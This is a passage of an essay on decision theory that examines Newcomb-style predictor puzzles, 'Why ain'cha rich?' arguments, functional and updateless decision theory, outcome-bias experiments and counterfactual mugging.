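Halfer: 999p / 1,000 = 0.1, so p is about 0.10

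A thirder is in equilibrium if she thinks that about one original in 9,000 wishes for the perfect life, and a halfer is in equilibrium if she thinks that about one in ten does. The thirder's figure is so small because she gives extra weight to the world with a thousand people in it. But both have a credence of about 10% that they themselves will wish for the perfect life.

These figures must represent the woman's uncertainty about the one decision that she and all her duplicates will reach. If each clone instead had an independent 10% chance of wishing for the perfect life, most clones would wish for eggs, and a woman who had just wished for eggs couldn't conclude that she was the original. So Arntzenius's reading, on which an equilibrium is a state of belief and involves no randomising, suits the genie case better than Johnny's.

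In equilibrium the perfect life is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−1000) = −10, the same as the eggs, so on Joyce's view she may make either wish. But Leong located the regret just after the wish, when she is no longer in equilibrium and regrets her wish as much as if she had never deliberated. Under Wedgwood's rule, by contrast, only one wish is right in each version. She should ask for eggs in version B, where they score −55 and the perfect life about −494, and for the perfect life in version A, where it dominates.

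A coin toss could help the man in Damascus, but it would make the woman's prospects worse. Being undecided doesn't help him, because the book records where he will end up, and he still dies nine times in ten. But if he tossed a coin that Death couldn't foresee, he would survive half the time. If the woman tossed such a coin and the genie guessed "perfect life" half the time, it would make 999 clones in those cases, each with an even chance of torture. Whether she is a halfer or a thirder, that prospect is far worse than being pelted with eggs. She doesn't need a coin to avoid torture, because she already has a wish that keeps her safe. Her trouble is that once she has made it, she can see that she was never in danger.

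## If one group of choosers ends up richer, did the others choose wrongly?

A woman who wished to be covered in egg is worse off than she would have been with a perfect life. But she is far better off than most of the people who wished for a perfect life, because the genie is torturing them. A follower of EDT may think this proves her wish was the right one. One-boxers have long defended their choice in Newcomb's problem with a similar comparison between groups.

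### Why ain'cha rich?

People who take one box mostly leave with a million dollars, and people who take both mostly leave with a thousand. So a one-boxer can ask a two-boxer who claims to be more rational, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, turn this taunt into an argument:

1. On average, people who take one box get more than people who take both.
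2. Everyone can see this in advance.
3. So taking one box foreseeably does better.
4. CDT therefore tells people to take the option that foreseeably does worse.

They conclude that it is rational to take one box.

Causal theorists accept that one-boxers are richer. David Lewis (1981) wrote in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that he wasn't rich because "riches were reserved for the irrational". They argue that most two-boxers end up poorer because the predictor gave them worse options, and that two-boxers still take the better of the two options they have.

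Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024), in *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, point out that each side can use this reply. If a two-boxer asks a millionaire why she isn't $1,000 richer, the millionaire can say that $1,001,000 is reserved for the irrational, since only a two-boxer can get it. They think each side can make the other look absurd this way without showing that the other is irrational.

Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, supports Lewis with a case in which an observer puts the million in the opaque box if he judges that the chooser has blue eyes. Suppose that blue-eyed people happen to take one box and everyone else takes both. The one-boxers get rich, but each would have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Even under EDT they should take both, because they already know their eye colour. The two-boxer in Newcomb's problem doesn't have this kind of knowledge about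 herself, so the cases aren't exactly alike, but the example does show that a group can be richer without having chosen better.

Sometimes, though, wealth is good evidence of wise choices. Wells describes a box that holds a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice, depending on a fair coin flip. People can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Those who take it for free gain $1,000 on average, and those who pay lose $2,000. Both groups had the same opportunities, so the best explanation for the difference is that paying was foolish.

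Whether two-boxers had an opportunity to get the million depends on what counts as an opportunity. *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* compares them with someone who acts of her own accord, unaware that a device would have intervened if she had been about to do otherwise. Many philosophers say the device deprives her of the opportunity to do otherwise, even though it never intervenes. The paper argues that anyone who says this can't defend two-boxers by saying they never had an opportunity to get the million. One possible reason is that these philosophers judge a person's opportunities by what would have happened if she had been inclined to act differently. If a two-boxer had been inclined to take one box, the million would probably have been there.

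Another reply is to measure how much a choice adds to the chooser's wealth. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow imagines a two-boxer who concludes that creating wealth in the long run, rather than merely having it, is a sign of rationality. If the contents of the opaque box are held fixed, every one-boxer makes herself $1,000 poorer than she would have been had she taken both boxes. A one-boxer will object to holding the contents fixed, and whether to do so is what she and the two-boxer disagree about.

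### A bet that evidentialists lose

Arntzenius tried to turn the argument against EDT. He returned to Harry's baseball bets. The Yankees win 90% of games, a bet on them wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. This time Mary bets on one of the teams before each game. Just before she chooses, someone who perfectly predicts both her bets and the results tells her whether she will win.

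If Mary hears that she will win, EDT gives:

V(Yankees) = $1

V(Red Sox) = $2

If she hears that she will lose, it gives:

V(Yankees) = −$2

V(Red Sox) = −$1

So she always backs the Red Sox, and her average result is 0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1 = −$0.70. Arntzenius's causal theorist stays 90% confident in the Yankees whatever she hears:

U(Yankees) = 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70

U(Red Sox) = 0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1 = −$0.70

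She backs the Yankees every time and gains 70 cents a game on average. Mary would do just as well if she covered her ears during the announcement, because without it EDT also favours the Yankees.

| | Told she will win | Told she will lose | Average per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always backs the Yankees | $1, in 90% of games | −$2, in 10% of games | $0.70 |
| Always backs the Red Sox | $2, in 10% of games | −$1, in 90% of games | −$0.70 |

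Ahmed and Price object that this comparison averages over the wrong group of bets. Schwarz's blog post *Why ain'cha rich?* explains Ahmed's view that what a chooser can foresee depends on what she knows when she decides. On this view, Mary should compare herself only with people who heard the same announcement, and among them the Red Sox backers always do $1 better.

But this is much like the two-boxer's reply. She compares herself only with people whose opaque boxes held the same amount, and among them the two-boxers always get $1,000 more. Ahmed groups choosers who have the same information, while Schwarz groups choosers who face the same relevant facts outside their control. Schwarz admits that he can't justify his grouping without assuming something his opponents deny, and says that Ahmed can't either. He concludes that "Why ain'cha rich?" arguments always beg the question.

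### Does the announcement change the problem?

Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, warns against reasoning that if you have been told you will lose, you might as well choose the bet that loses less. He imagines a woman who has to flip one of two coins. The black one lands heads two times in three, and the white one lands tails two times in three. If she flips the black coin, she gains $90 on heads and loses $90 on tails. If she flips the white one, she neither gains nor loses money. An oracle tells her that the coin she flips will land tails.

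If she flips the white coin, as it seems obvious she should, then the oracle's news was about that coin, and the black one would still have had a two-thirds chance of heads. Flipping the black coin would have been worth $30 on average. She knows that the coin she flips will land tails, but not that the other one would have landed tails too.

Mary is in a similar position. If she backs the Red Sox and loses, then the Yankees have won, and she would have won $1 by betting on them. She knew she would lose the bet she made, but that didn't mean she would have lost whichever team she backed.

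The announcement also causes trouble for Arntzenius's causal theorist. If she initially thinks she is equally likely to back either team, she should stay 90% confident in the Yankees after either announcement. But suppose she knows that she always backs them. When she hears that she will lose, she can infer that the Yankees will lose, so the Red Sox bet looks $4 better. If she then becomes sure that she will back the Red Sox and lose, she must expect the Yankees to win, and the Yankees bet looks $2 better. Like the man in Damascus, she will regret whichever choice she settles on.

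If she hears that she will win, she has the opposite problem, because confidence that she will back either team, the Yankees or the Red Sox, gives her a reason to back that team. Gallow thinks CDT is flawed because its advice can depend in this way on what people expect themselves to do, but he says this flaw also shows up in cases without news from the future.

So CDT doesn't guarantee the 70 cents. To earn it, the causal theorist has to keep backing the Yankees even in the one game in ten when she can infer from the announcement and her own habits that they will lose.

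She also can't switch teams whenever she expects to lose. Suppose she backs the Yankees if she hears that she will win, and the Red Sox if she hears that she will lose. If the Red Sox are going to win, the predictor can't tell her the truth. If he says she will win, she backs the Yankees and loses, and if he says she will lose, she backs the Red Sox and wins. Ahmed and Price call Arntzenius's example subtly incoherent, drawing on the philosopher Michael Dummett's work on whether people can coherently believe that an effect comes before its cause. This difficulty doesn't arise with Mary, because she backs the Red Sox whatever she hears.

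### Giving everyone the same chances

Wells thinks Arntzenius's argument fails, and he offers a case in which everyone has an equal opportunity to do well. He goes back to the check and the invoice. A fair coin again settles what is in the box, and people can again pay $3,000 for it or take it for free. Before they choose, a predictor forecasts whether they will pay and sets a light:

- If the box holds the check and he expects the chooser to take it for free, he turns the light on.
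- If it holds the invoice and he expects her to pay, he turns the light off.
- Otherwise he tosses a coin to decide.

The chooser may look at the light before deciding about the box, or pay $2,000 not to see it.

Suppose the predictor is never wrong. If the light is on and she pays for the box, the box must hold the check, because the predictor would have turned the light off if it held the invoice. She gains $6,000 − $3,000 = $3,000. If she takes the box for free, there is still a one in three chance of the invoice, so her average gain is about $2,667. The calculation for the other light is similar, and under EDT the options have these values:

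| | Pay for the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

A follower of EDT would therefore pay for the box whichever light she saw. She can foresee this and knows that paying for the box loses $2,000 on average, so she pays the $2,000 fee not to see the light and takes the box for free. On average she ends up $1,000 poorer. A follower of CDT looks at the light, takes the box for free, and ends up $1,000 richer on average. The coin settled what was in the box before the predictor acted, so a defender of EDT can't say that the follower of CDT had better boxes to choose from.

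*Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) reports Ahmed's reply that the two choosers are in different situations when they decide whether to pay the fee. One expects to follow EDT after seeing the light, and the other CDT. A causal theorist who expected to become an evidentialist before the second decision would pay the fee too. Weatherson answers that expectations also differ in Newcomb's problem, since the one-boxer expects to find a million dollars and the two-boxer expects an empty box. If such differences make a comparison unfair, evidentialists can't use Newcomb's problem against CDT.

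Weatherson also has an example that avoids this complaint. A fair coin lands, and only the chooser sees it. She announces "Up" or "Down", and a demon guesses how the coin landed. The demon has already predicted, almost perfectly, what she would announce after heads and what she would announce after tails. If her announcement surprises him, or if he expected the same one either way, he guesses at random. Her payoffs are in units of utility:

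| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, and she says "Up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, and she says "Down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, and she says "Up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, and she says "Down" | 0 | 44 |

Everyone says "Up" after heads. A follower of EDT says "Down" after tails, because the demon will have foreseen it and will guess tails, which gives her 44. If she said "Up", he would have foreseen that too and would guess at random, giving her an average of 34. But because she says "Down" only after tails, her announcement always reveals how the coin landed, and she gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42.

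Wedgwood's version of causal decision theory has her choose by how much each option beats the other. If the demon expects "Up" after tails, "Up" is better by 12, and if he expects "Down", "Down" is better by only 4. So she says "Up" however the coin lands. The demon learns nothing and guesses at random, and she averages (40 + 400 + 40 + 28)/4 = 127. Arntzenius's causal theory does worse because it would have her say "Down" after tails, as EDT does.

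Weatherson doesn't think this refutes EDT. If the 400 payoff were less than 60, the evidentialist would come out ahead on average. But the size of that payoff shouldn't affect what she says after tails, because she can get it only after heads, when everyone says "Up" anyway. He thinks such comparisons show which theory it would have been best to adopt beforehand, which is not how either EDT or CDT evaluates a choice.

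### Who gets rich when both boxes are transparent?

In another of Arntzenius's examples, the chooser sees what is in both of Newcomb's boxes before she decides. The predictor still puts in the million only if it expects her to leave the $1,000. Followers of EDT and CDT take both boxes whatever they see. The predictor foresees this, so they nearly always find $1,000 and an empty box. The people who find the million are mostly those who will leave the $1,000 even though they can see it. Arntzenius calls them insane, and he doesn't think getting rich makes them any more rational.

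Most evidentialists would agree, but they then need to explain why ending up richer counts in favour of one-boxing only when the opaque box is closed. Ahmed answers that someone who can see an empty box can't foreseeably get a million from it, whatever she does. Wells calculates that, with a 90% reliable predictor, an evidentialist would pay up to $799,000 to avoid looking into the opaque box before choosing. Someone who looked for free and took only the million would end up richer than an evidentialist who paid not to look.

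Defenders of functional decision theory (FDT) think the people Arntzenius calls insane are choosing correctly. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed FDT, which resembles UDT. Its followers ask what would happen if FDT recommended each option. If it recommended taking both boxes, the predictor would have foreseen that they would take both and would probably have left out the million. So they take only the box that may hold the million. On the rare occasions when the predictor is wrong and this box is empty, they still leave the $1,000 behind.

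In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz questions whether ending up richer makes followers of functional decision theory (FDT) more successful. Someone who sees a million dollars does better by taking both boxes, and so does someone who sees an empty box. FDT's followers do better only if we also count their greater chance of seeing the million. A reader replied that if the predictor is infallible, nobody who takes both boxes could have seen the million, so the first comparison includes an impossible situation. Schwarz answered that he meant a very reliable but fallible predictor.

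Schwarz raises the same problem about blackmail. Suppose someone will ruin you unless you pay her $1, and you know that nothing like this will ever happen to you again. Under FDT, you should refuse, because people who refuse are less likely to face blackmail. He thinks refusing would be insane, since you are already being blackmailed.

He does see a point in asking how well a way of deciding works over a whole life. An engineer who wanted to build a successful agent would care how often it faced blackmail. But which way of deciding worked best would depend on the agent's surroundings. If someone gave followers of FDT terrible options and followers of CDT excellent ones, the engineer should avoid FDT. The reader who defended FDT said this couldn't count against it, because no theory can protect its followers from someone who punishes them for following it. Lewis said much the same about two-boxers,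 though Yudkowsky would reject the comparison, since Newcomb's predictor responds only to choices.

Schwarz thinks FDT could make people's lives worse even if nobody was trying to punish them. He imagines a man who knows that having children would make him miserable, but who values existing even if he is miserable. The man believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, the man might never have been born. So if he follows FDT, he has children and is miserable. A follower of CDT in his position would stay childless and be happier.

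### Counting winners among copies

In Newcomb's problem, everyone agrees on who the one-boxers and two-boxers are, and each chooser counts once. When a predictor copies choosers, it is less clear how to count them. Suppose 100 women meet the genie from version A, which tortures its clones whatever they wish. Half of the women wish for eggs and half for the perfect life. The genie makes 999 clones for each woman who wishes for the perfect life. Counting the clones, 50 people have wished for eggs and 50,000 for the perfect life.

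| | Wished for eggs | Wished for the perfect life |
|---|---|---|
| Average for the originals | −10 | 100 |
| Average for everyone | −10 | −998.9 |
| Total for everyone | −500 | −49,945,000 |

The ranking depends on whom we include, as it did when a follower of UDT had to decide whose welfare to count. Comparing only the originals favours the perfect life, while comparing averages or totals strongly favours the eggs.

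Ahmed and Schwarz disagree over how to group choosers, and their standards give opposite answers here. Everyone in front of the genie has the same information, so by Ahmed's standard the women who wished for eggs should compare themselves with all 50,000 of the others. By Schwarz's standard, they should compare themselves only with other originals, because nobody can control whether she is a clone. The clones can't be compared with anyone, because no clone wished for eggs, though under the genie's rules a clone who did would have been tortured too.

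Lewis's reply also works for the clones. They are badly off because torture was their only option, whereas every woman who wished for eggs could have had a perfect life. A woman who wished for eggs can't answer, as a one-boxer might, that only someone the predictor misjudged ever gets the bigger prize, because the genie is never wrong and one in every thousand people who wish for the perfect life still gets it.

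Gallow's measure of what a choice adds favours the perfect life in version A however we count, because that wish helps an original and makes no difference to a clone. In version B, where wishing for eggs would have spared a clone, the result again depends on how we count, because each clone loses far more by wishing for the perfect life than an original gains.

The genie would have to make and torture 999 clones whatever it foresaw to give everyone the same opportunities, as Wells recommends. People who wished for the perfect life would then average −998.9, and people who wished for eggs would average −999.01. Those who wished for the perfect life would do better whether we compared only the originals, the averages or the totals. But a follower of EDT would also wish for the perfect life, because her wish would no longer be evidence about whether she was a clone.

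## Should a choice be judged by what was known before it or after it?

Comparing two groups of choosers by how rich they end up means judging their choices by the results. People judge single choices this way too, although a chooser can act only on what she knows at the time. In predictor puzzles, a plan that looked best before the predictor acted can also look foolish to the person who has to carry it out.

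### Evidence, facts and earlier plans

The woman who bet on a white ball and drew the black one was right to accept the bet given her evidence, but wrong given the facts. Philosophers often describe these standards as two senses of "ought". What someone subjectively ought to do depends on what she has reason to believe, and what she objectively ought to do depends on the facts.

A third standard is the plan she would have made before she had some of the information she used to choose. This standard makes no difference in the ball example, since she learned nothing about the ball between hearing of the bet and accepting it.

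A follower of updateless decision theory (UDT) judges a choice by an earlier plan. This fits neither sense of "ought", because it ignores evidence that the chooser has when she acts.

### How results affect people's verdicts

Even people who try to judge a decision by the evidence behind it tend to let the result influence them. Baron and Hershey (1988) demonstrated this in five experiments in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*. In the first, 20 students rated the thinking behind 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had stopped working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. The students rated his physician's decision to operate 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.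 Across all the matched cases, ratings were 0.70 higher after a success.

The students may have suspected that the physician knew more than they did. Another experiment used simple gambles to rule this out. A man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his decision to gamble an average of 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. If he took the $200, they rated his decision 15.1 when the gamble would have paid nothing, but only 9.3 when it would have paid $300, although he got $200 in both cases. The participants were comparing his result with what the other option would have paid, as people do when they regret a choice, and they rated his thinking lower when the other option would have paid more.

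In the last experiment, 111 students imagined a classmate choosing between two decks of cards on behalf of them both. A red card would win them $20 each. Half the cards in one deck were red, and nobody knew the proportion in the other. In one version, the classmate drew a red card from the unknown deck, switched to the half-red deck, and drew red again. Switching was a poor decision, because the first red card was evidence that the unknown deck had plenty of others. In another version, the classmate drew a black card from the unknown deck, sensibly switched, and drew black again. Yet 13 students became more willing to let the winner choose for them again, and only one became less willing. For the loser, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

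Baron and Hershey think that results are sometimes relevant. If we don't know what a decision-maker knew, a disaster is some evidence that she ignored a warning. People can also learn from results about the odds in similar decisions, as with the red card. But most of their participants already had all the relevant probabilities, so the result gave them no new information.

Knowing the result can also make it seem more predictable than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. This might make an unlucky decision look careless, but *Looking back on the London Olympics* (Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch) reports that outcome and hindsight affect people's evaluations independently.

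In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) registered their predictions and then repeated the bypass case with 692 people online. Each participant read only one version, so nobody could compare a success with a failure. The effect size, d, is the difference between the two average ratings divided by the standard deviation of the ratings.

| Who chose the operation | Rating if it succeeded | Rating if it failed | d |
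|---|---|---|---|
| The physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| The patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

These effects are large. In the 1988 experiment the same two comparisons gave 0.53 and 0.21, but each student rated both versions, and many remembered their first rating and repeated it. The replication used only one medical case. It also had no group that read the case without being told the result, so it can't show whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them.

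The two studies also differ in whether participants thought outcomes should count. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their first 20 students, and seven said outcomes shouldn't count. These seven still gave higher ratings after successes, breaking their own rule. In the replication, only 44 people said the outcome probably or definitely shouldn't count. They showed the bias too (d = 0.64, 95% CI 0.21 to 1.08), but most of the others thought the outcome should count. Showing that these others were mistaken requires the argument that nobody can base a decision on a result that hasn't happened yet.

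Outcome bias may explain a good deal of everyday regret, although both studies were about other people's decisions. It doesn't explain the regret of the woman who asked the genie for eggs, because she got exactly what she expected.

### Counterfactual mugging

In *Counterfactual Mugging*, a forum post by Vladimir Nesov, the chooser learns that she has lost before she decides, whereas the woman who bet on the ball learned it afterwards. Omega, an honest and perfect predictor, tells the chooser that it has tossed a fair coin. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it had predicted that she would hand over $100 after tails. The coin landed tails, and Omega asks for the $100. She had never heard of the game, she won't meet Omega again, and paying will have no effect beyond the loss of $100.

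Before the toss, the plans are worth:

Pay after tails: 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

Refuse after tails: $0

The plan to pay is better as long as Omega is right more than 50.5% of the time about whether she would pay.

She should pay if her choice is judged by the earlier plan. She should refuse if it is judged by her evidence, because she knows that paying will cost her $100 and bring her nothing. Judging by the facts gives the same answer, since she already knows all the relevant ones. According to LessWrong's page on the puzzle, she should refuse under CDT and EDT but pay under UDT. Paying has no value as good news under EDT, because she has already learned that she won't get the $10,000.

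If she pays, she can regret it immediately. But a commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* points out that someone who would refuse may have regrets too. Half the time the coin lands heads, and Omega tells her that she would have got $10,000 if she had been the sort of person who pays, so she will wish she had been. Unlike the payer's regret, which is about an act, hers is about her character.

Another commenter suggested a more familiar case. A company is selling 100 tickets at $100 each for a prize of $10,000, and the first 98 have all lost. It brings the last two to a woman's house while she is out, so her neighbour Bob buys one for her with his own money. The ticket is worth $5,000 when he buys it, but it loses, and he asks her for $100. Several readers agreed that she should pay him back. Others said she would be paying for the sake of the friendship, or to encourage Bob to do such favours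 again. It is also unclear whether Bob would have kept a winning ticket from her if he had expected her not to repay him. The case makes paying Omega seem more natural, but partly because it adds reasons to pay that Nesov left out.

LessWrong also describes a poker game by Scott Garrabrant that needs no coin-tossing stranger. Player A draws a card, equally likely to be high or low, and may show it. Player B can predict how A plays, but can't see her once she has drawn. B then announces the probability p that the card is high, and A loses p² dollars. With a low card, A can reduce her loss to zero by showing it. But if she always shows low cards, B will know that any card she hides is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever it is. The plans cost her:

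Show low cards: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $1 = $0.50

Never show a card: (0.5)² = $0.25

The better plan requires A to hold a low card and lose 25 cents she could easily have saved. Garrabrant prefers this example because Omega seems to be tricking people, whereas A creates her own difficulty by wanting to keep a secret.

### When the planner always comes out ahead

Leong and another forum member independently proposed a symmetrical version of the mugging. Omega asks the chooser for $100 whichever way the coin lands. It then pays her $10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

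| Plan | After heads | After tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only after heads | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay only after tails | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

If she holds fixed what she would have done after the other result, refusing always leaves her $100 better off. But someone who refuses after both results gets nothing, while someone who pays after both gets $9,900. Supporters of planning conclude that a chooser should consider how the coin might have landed.

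A commenter objected that the chooser can decide to pay without caring about the money she would have won in other circumstances. If she knows that she will make the same choice after either result, then paying is evidence that she would have paid after the other one, and so that Omega is about to give her $10,000. That would be enough reason for a follower of EDT to pay. One suggested repair is to have Omega ask for $200 after tails. The two situations would then differ, so she could reasonably pay in one and refuse in the other.

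In the original mugging, only a possible version of her, for whom the coin landed heads, could gain from the plan. LessWrong contrasts this with Newcomb's problem and Parfit's Hitchhiker, in which the person who keeps to the plan benefits from it.

### The hitchhiker who has already reached town

Suppose that the hitchhiker values her life at $1,000,000 and the driver wants $100. If she is going to pay him, he always takes her to town. If she isn't, he still takes her 1% of the time. Her plans are worth:

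Pay in town: $1,000,000 − $100 = $999,900

Refuse in town: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

Leong suggested that a hitchhiker who reaches town and won't pay may need to care only about the one world in 100 where the driver rescues everybody. The table shows how much depends on this suggestion.

| | Average over all 100 worlds | Average over the worlds where she reaches town |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $999,900 | $999,900 |
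| Refuse | $10,000 | $1,000,000 |

Refusing comes out ahead in the second column only because that column leaves out the 99 worlds in which someone who would refuse dies in the desert. Judging a plan this way is like judging an operation by asking only the patients who survived it. The method is easier to defend for judging an act, since nothing she does in town can kill her in the desert.

The reader arguing with Leong asked whether he would also refuse to pay Omega, even though he would have committed himself to paying before the toss. Leong replied that a few days earlier he would have agreed to pay, but he was no longer sure. Someone who refuses can admit that she would have lost out if the coin had landed heads, but say that this doesn't matter because it landed tails. He also wondered why she should care about this hypothetical case rather than one in which Omega pays only people who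 would refuse. Finally, he asked why her decisions before and after the toss should have to agree, since she has learned something from it.

A hitchhiker who regrets paying can remind herself that she would almost certainly be dead if she hadn't been the sort of person who pays. The woman who pays Omega has no such consolation, because being that sort of person has only ever cost her money. A causal theorist will say that neither woman should have paid, even though the hitchhiker benefited from being someone who pays.

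### A choice whose other branch is empty

A hitchhiker who would have refused to pay has time, in the desert, to wish she were different. The chooser in another forum puzzle doesn't have even that. Omega shows her two boxes that each hold $100, and lets her take both or only box B. It then tells her that a god called Prometheus had many blueprints for human embryos. He created the people who he foresaw would take only box B in this situation, and filed the other blueprints away. His foresight was very good but not perfect.

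If she takes both boxes, she gets $200 instead of $100, and she doesn't stop existing. She can already see what was predicted, as she could if both of Newcomb's boxes were transparent. But most of the people who would take both boxes were never born.

Suppose Prometheus was right 99% of the time. Then 99 of every 100 blueprints for people who take one box became people, who now have $100 each. Only one of every 100 blueprints for people who take both became a person, who has $200. If we compare only people who exist, those who took both boxes are richer, so "Why ain'cha rich?" now counts against taking one. The people who lost out by being inclined to take both were never created, so none of them is poor. The few who were created have nothing to regret, but someone who takes one box can regret the $100 she left behind.

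One commenter thought the answer depended on how we value populations. Someone who wants the highest total welfare would favour taking one box, because more people then exist, while someone who wants the highest average would favour taking both. Other readers didn't mind the thought of never having existed. Another changed the stakes, so that Prometheus created only people who would mutilate themselves horribly rather than take a million dollars. This reader would take the million, because although people like him would be very rare in such a world, he already knew he was one of them.

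That reply is persuasive, and it seems equally persuasive when only $100 is at stake. It is also hard to say whose plan the chooser would be keeping to. The woman who met Omega existed before the coin toss, and the hitchhiker could have made up her mind in the desert. But the chooser Prometheus created did not exist before he chose the blueprints, so she could not have chosen a plan by then. At most she can imagine what she would have wanted if she had been asked.

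The puzzle's author extended the idea to evolution. Evolution also produces only people whose ancestors had children, so perhaps those who take one box should have as many children as they can, by immoral means if necessary. The author hoped that someone would refute this. Several readers answered that evolution involves no prediction. A woman's existence doesn't depend on her parents having predicted that she would have children, so staying childless doesn't make it any less likely.

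### Keeping to the plan or using all the evidence

Anyone who expected to meet Omega would have a good reason to commit herself to paying. Nesov imagines a contract under which she loses $1,000 to a third party if she refuses to pay the $100. If the coin landed tails, paying would then cost her less than refusing. Omega would foresee this, so the contract would have an expected value of $4,950 to her before the coin toss. According to LessWrong, people generally agree that she should bind herself if she can, and disagree only about what she should do if she hasn't.

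Carlsmith argues for paying anyway. A hitchhiker in the desert might willingly strap on a bomb that would blow off her arm if she failed to pay in town. If she values being bound to pay that much, he asks, why not skip the bomb and just pay? Leong's reader added that an AI expecting such offers would rewrite itself to accept them, so one might as well study the decision theory it would end up with.

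But binding oneself works only by affecting forecasts made afterwards. A causal theorist who resolves today to become someone who pays can expect to profit from Omega's later games, but not from a toss that has already landed tails. In Nesov's story she first hears of the game after the toss, so the argument gives her a reason to become someone who pays, but not to pay this time. For that, she would need a further reason to act as if she had promised before the toss, when she had no chance to do so.

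A principle that the philosopher William MacAskill calls Guaranteed Payoffs supports the other side. If someone is certain what each of her options will bring, she should choose the best one. A woman who pays Omega breaks this rule, as does a hitchhiker who pays in town. The rule seems even more compelling when breaking it would do more harm. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined Omega asking someone to murder 15 people, because it would have shared immensely valuable knowledge if the coin had landed heads. Another replied that anyone who thought she faced this choice had more likely gone insane. That suspicion is sensible, but it leaves open what she should do if she is sane.

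A defender of planning also has to say which evidence the planner should ignore. In Nesov's story, the woman never knew the rules without also knowing the result, so she never had a chance to make the "earlier" plan. Carlsmith asks how far back she is supposed to go. As a child she may have belonged to a religion she now rejects, and she would hardly want to follow the plans she would have made then.

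The answer can change what she should do. Commenters invented a rival called No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. If she plans before she knows which of them she will meet, paying Omega is better only if her chance of meeting No-mega is below about one in three. She can reply that she is facing Omega and has no reason to think No-mega exists. But then she is using what she has learned since then, which includes the fact that the coin landed tails, and that counts against paying.

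In a variant on LessWrong's page, Omega uses the 10,000th digit of pi instead of a coin, with odd counting as heads and even as tails. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit can reasonably treat odd and even as equally likely and plan to pay. If she then calculates it and finds that it is even, she can keep to her plan only by giving weight to a possibility she can prove never existed. Leong's reader thought she should still pay, but admitted that nobody knew how to define the probabilities she would be using.
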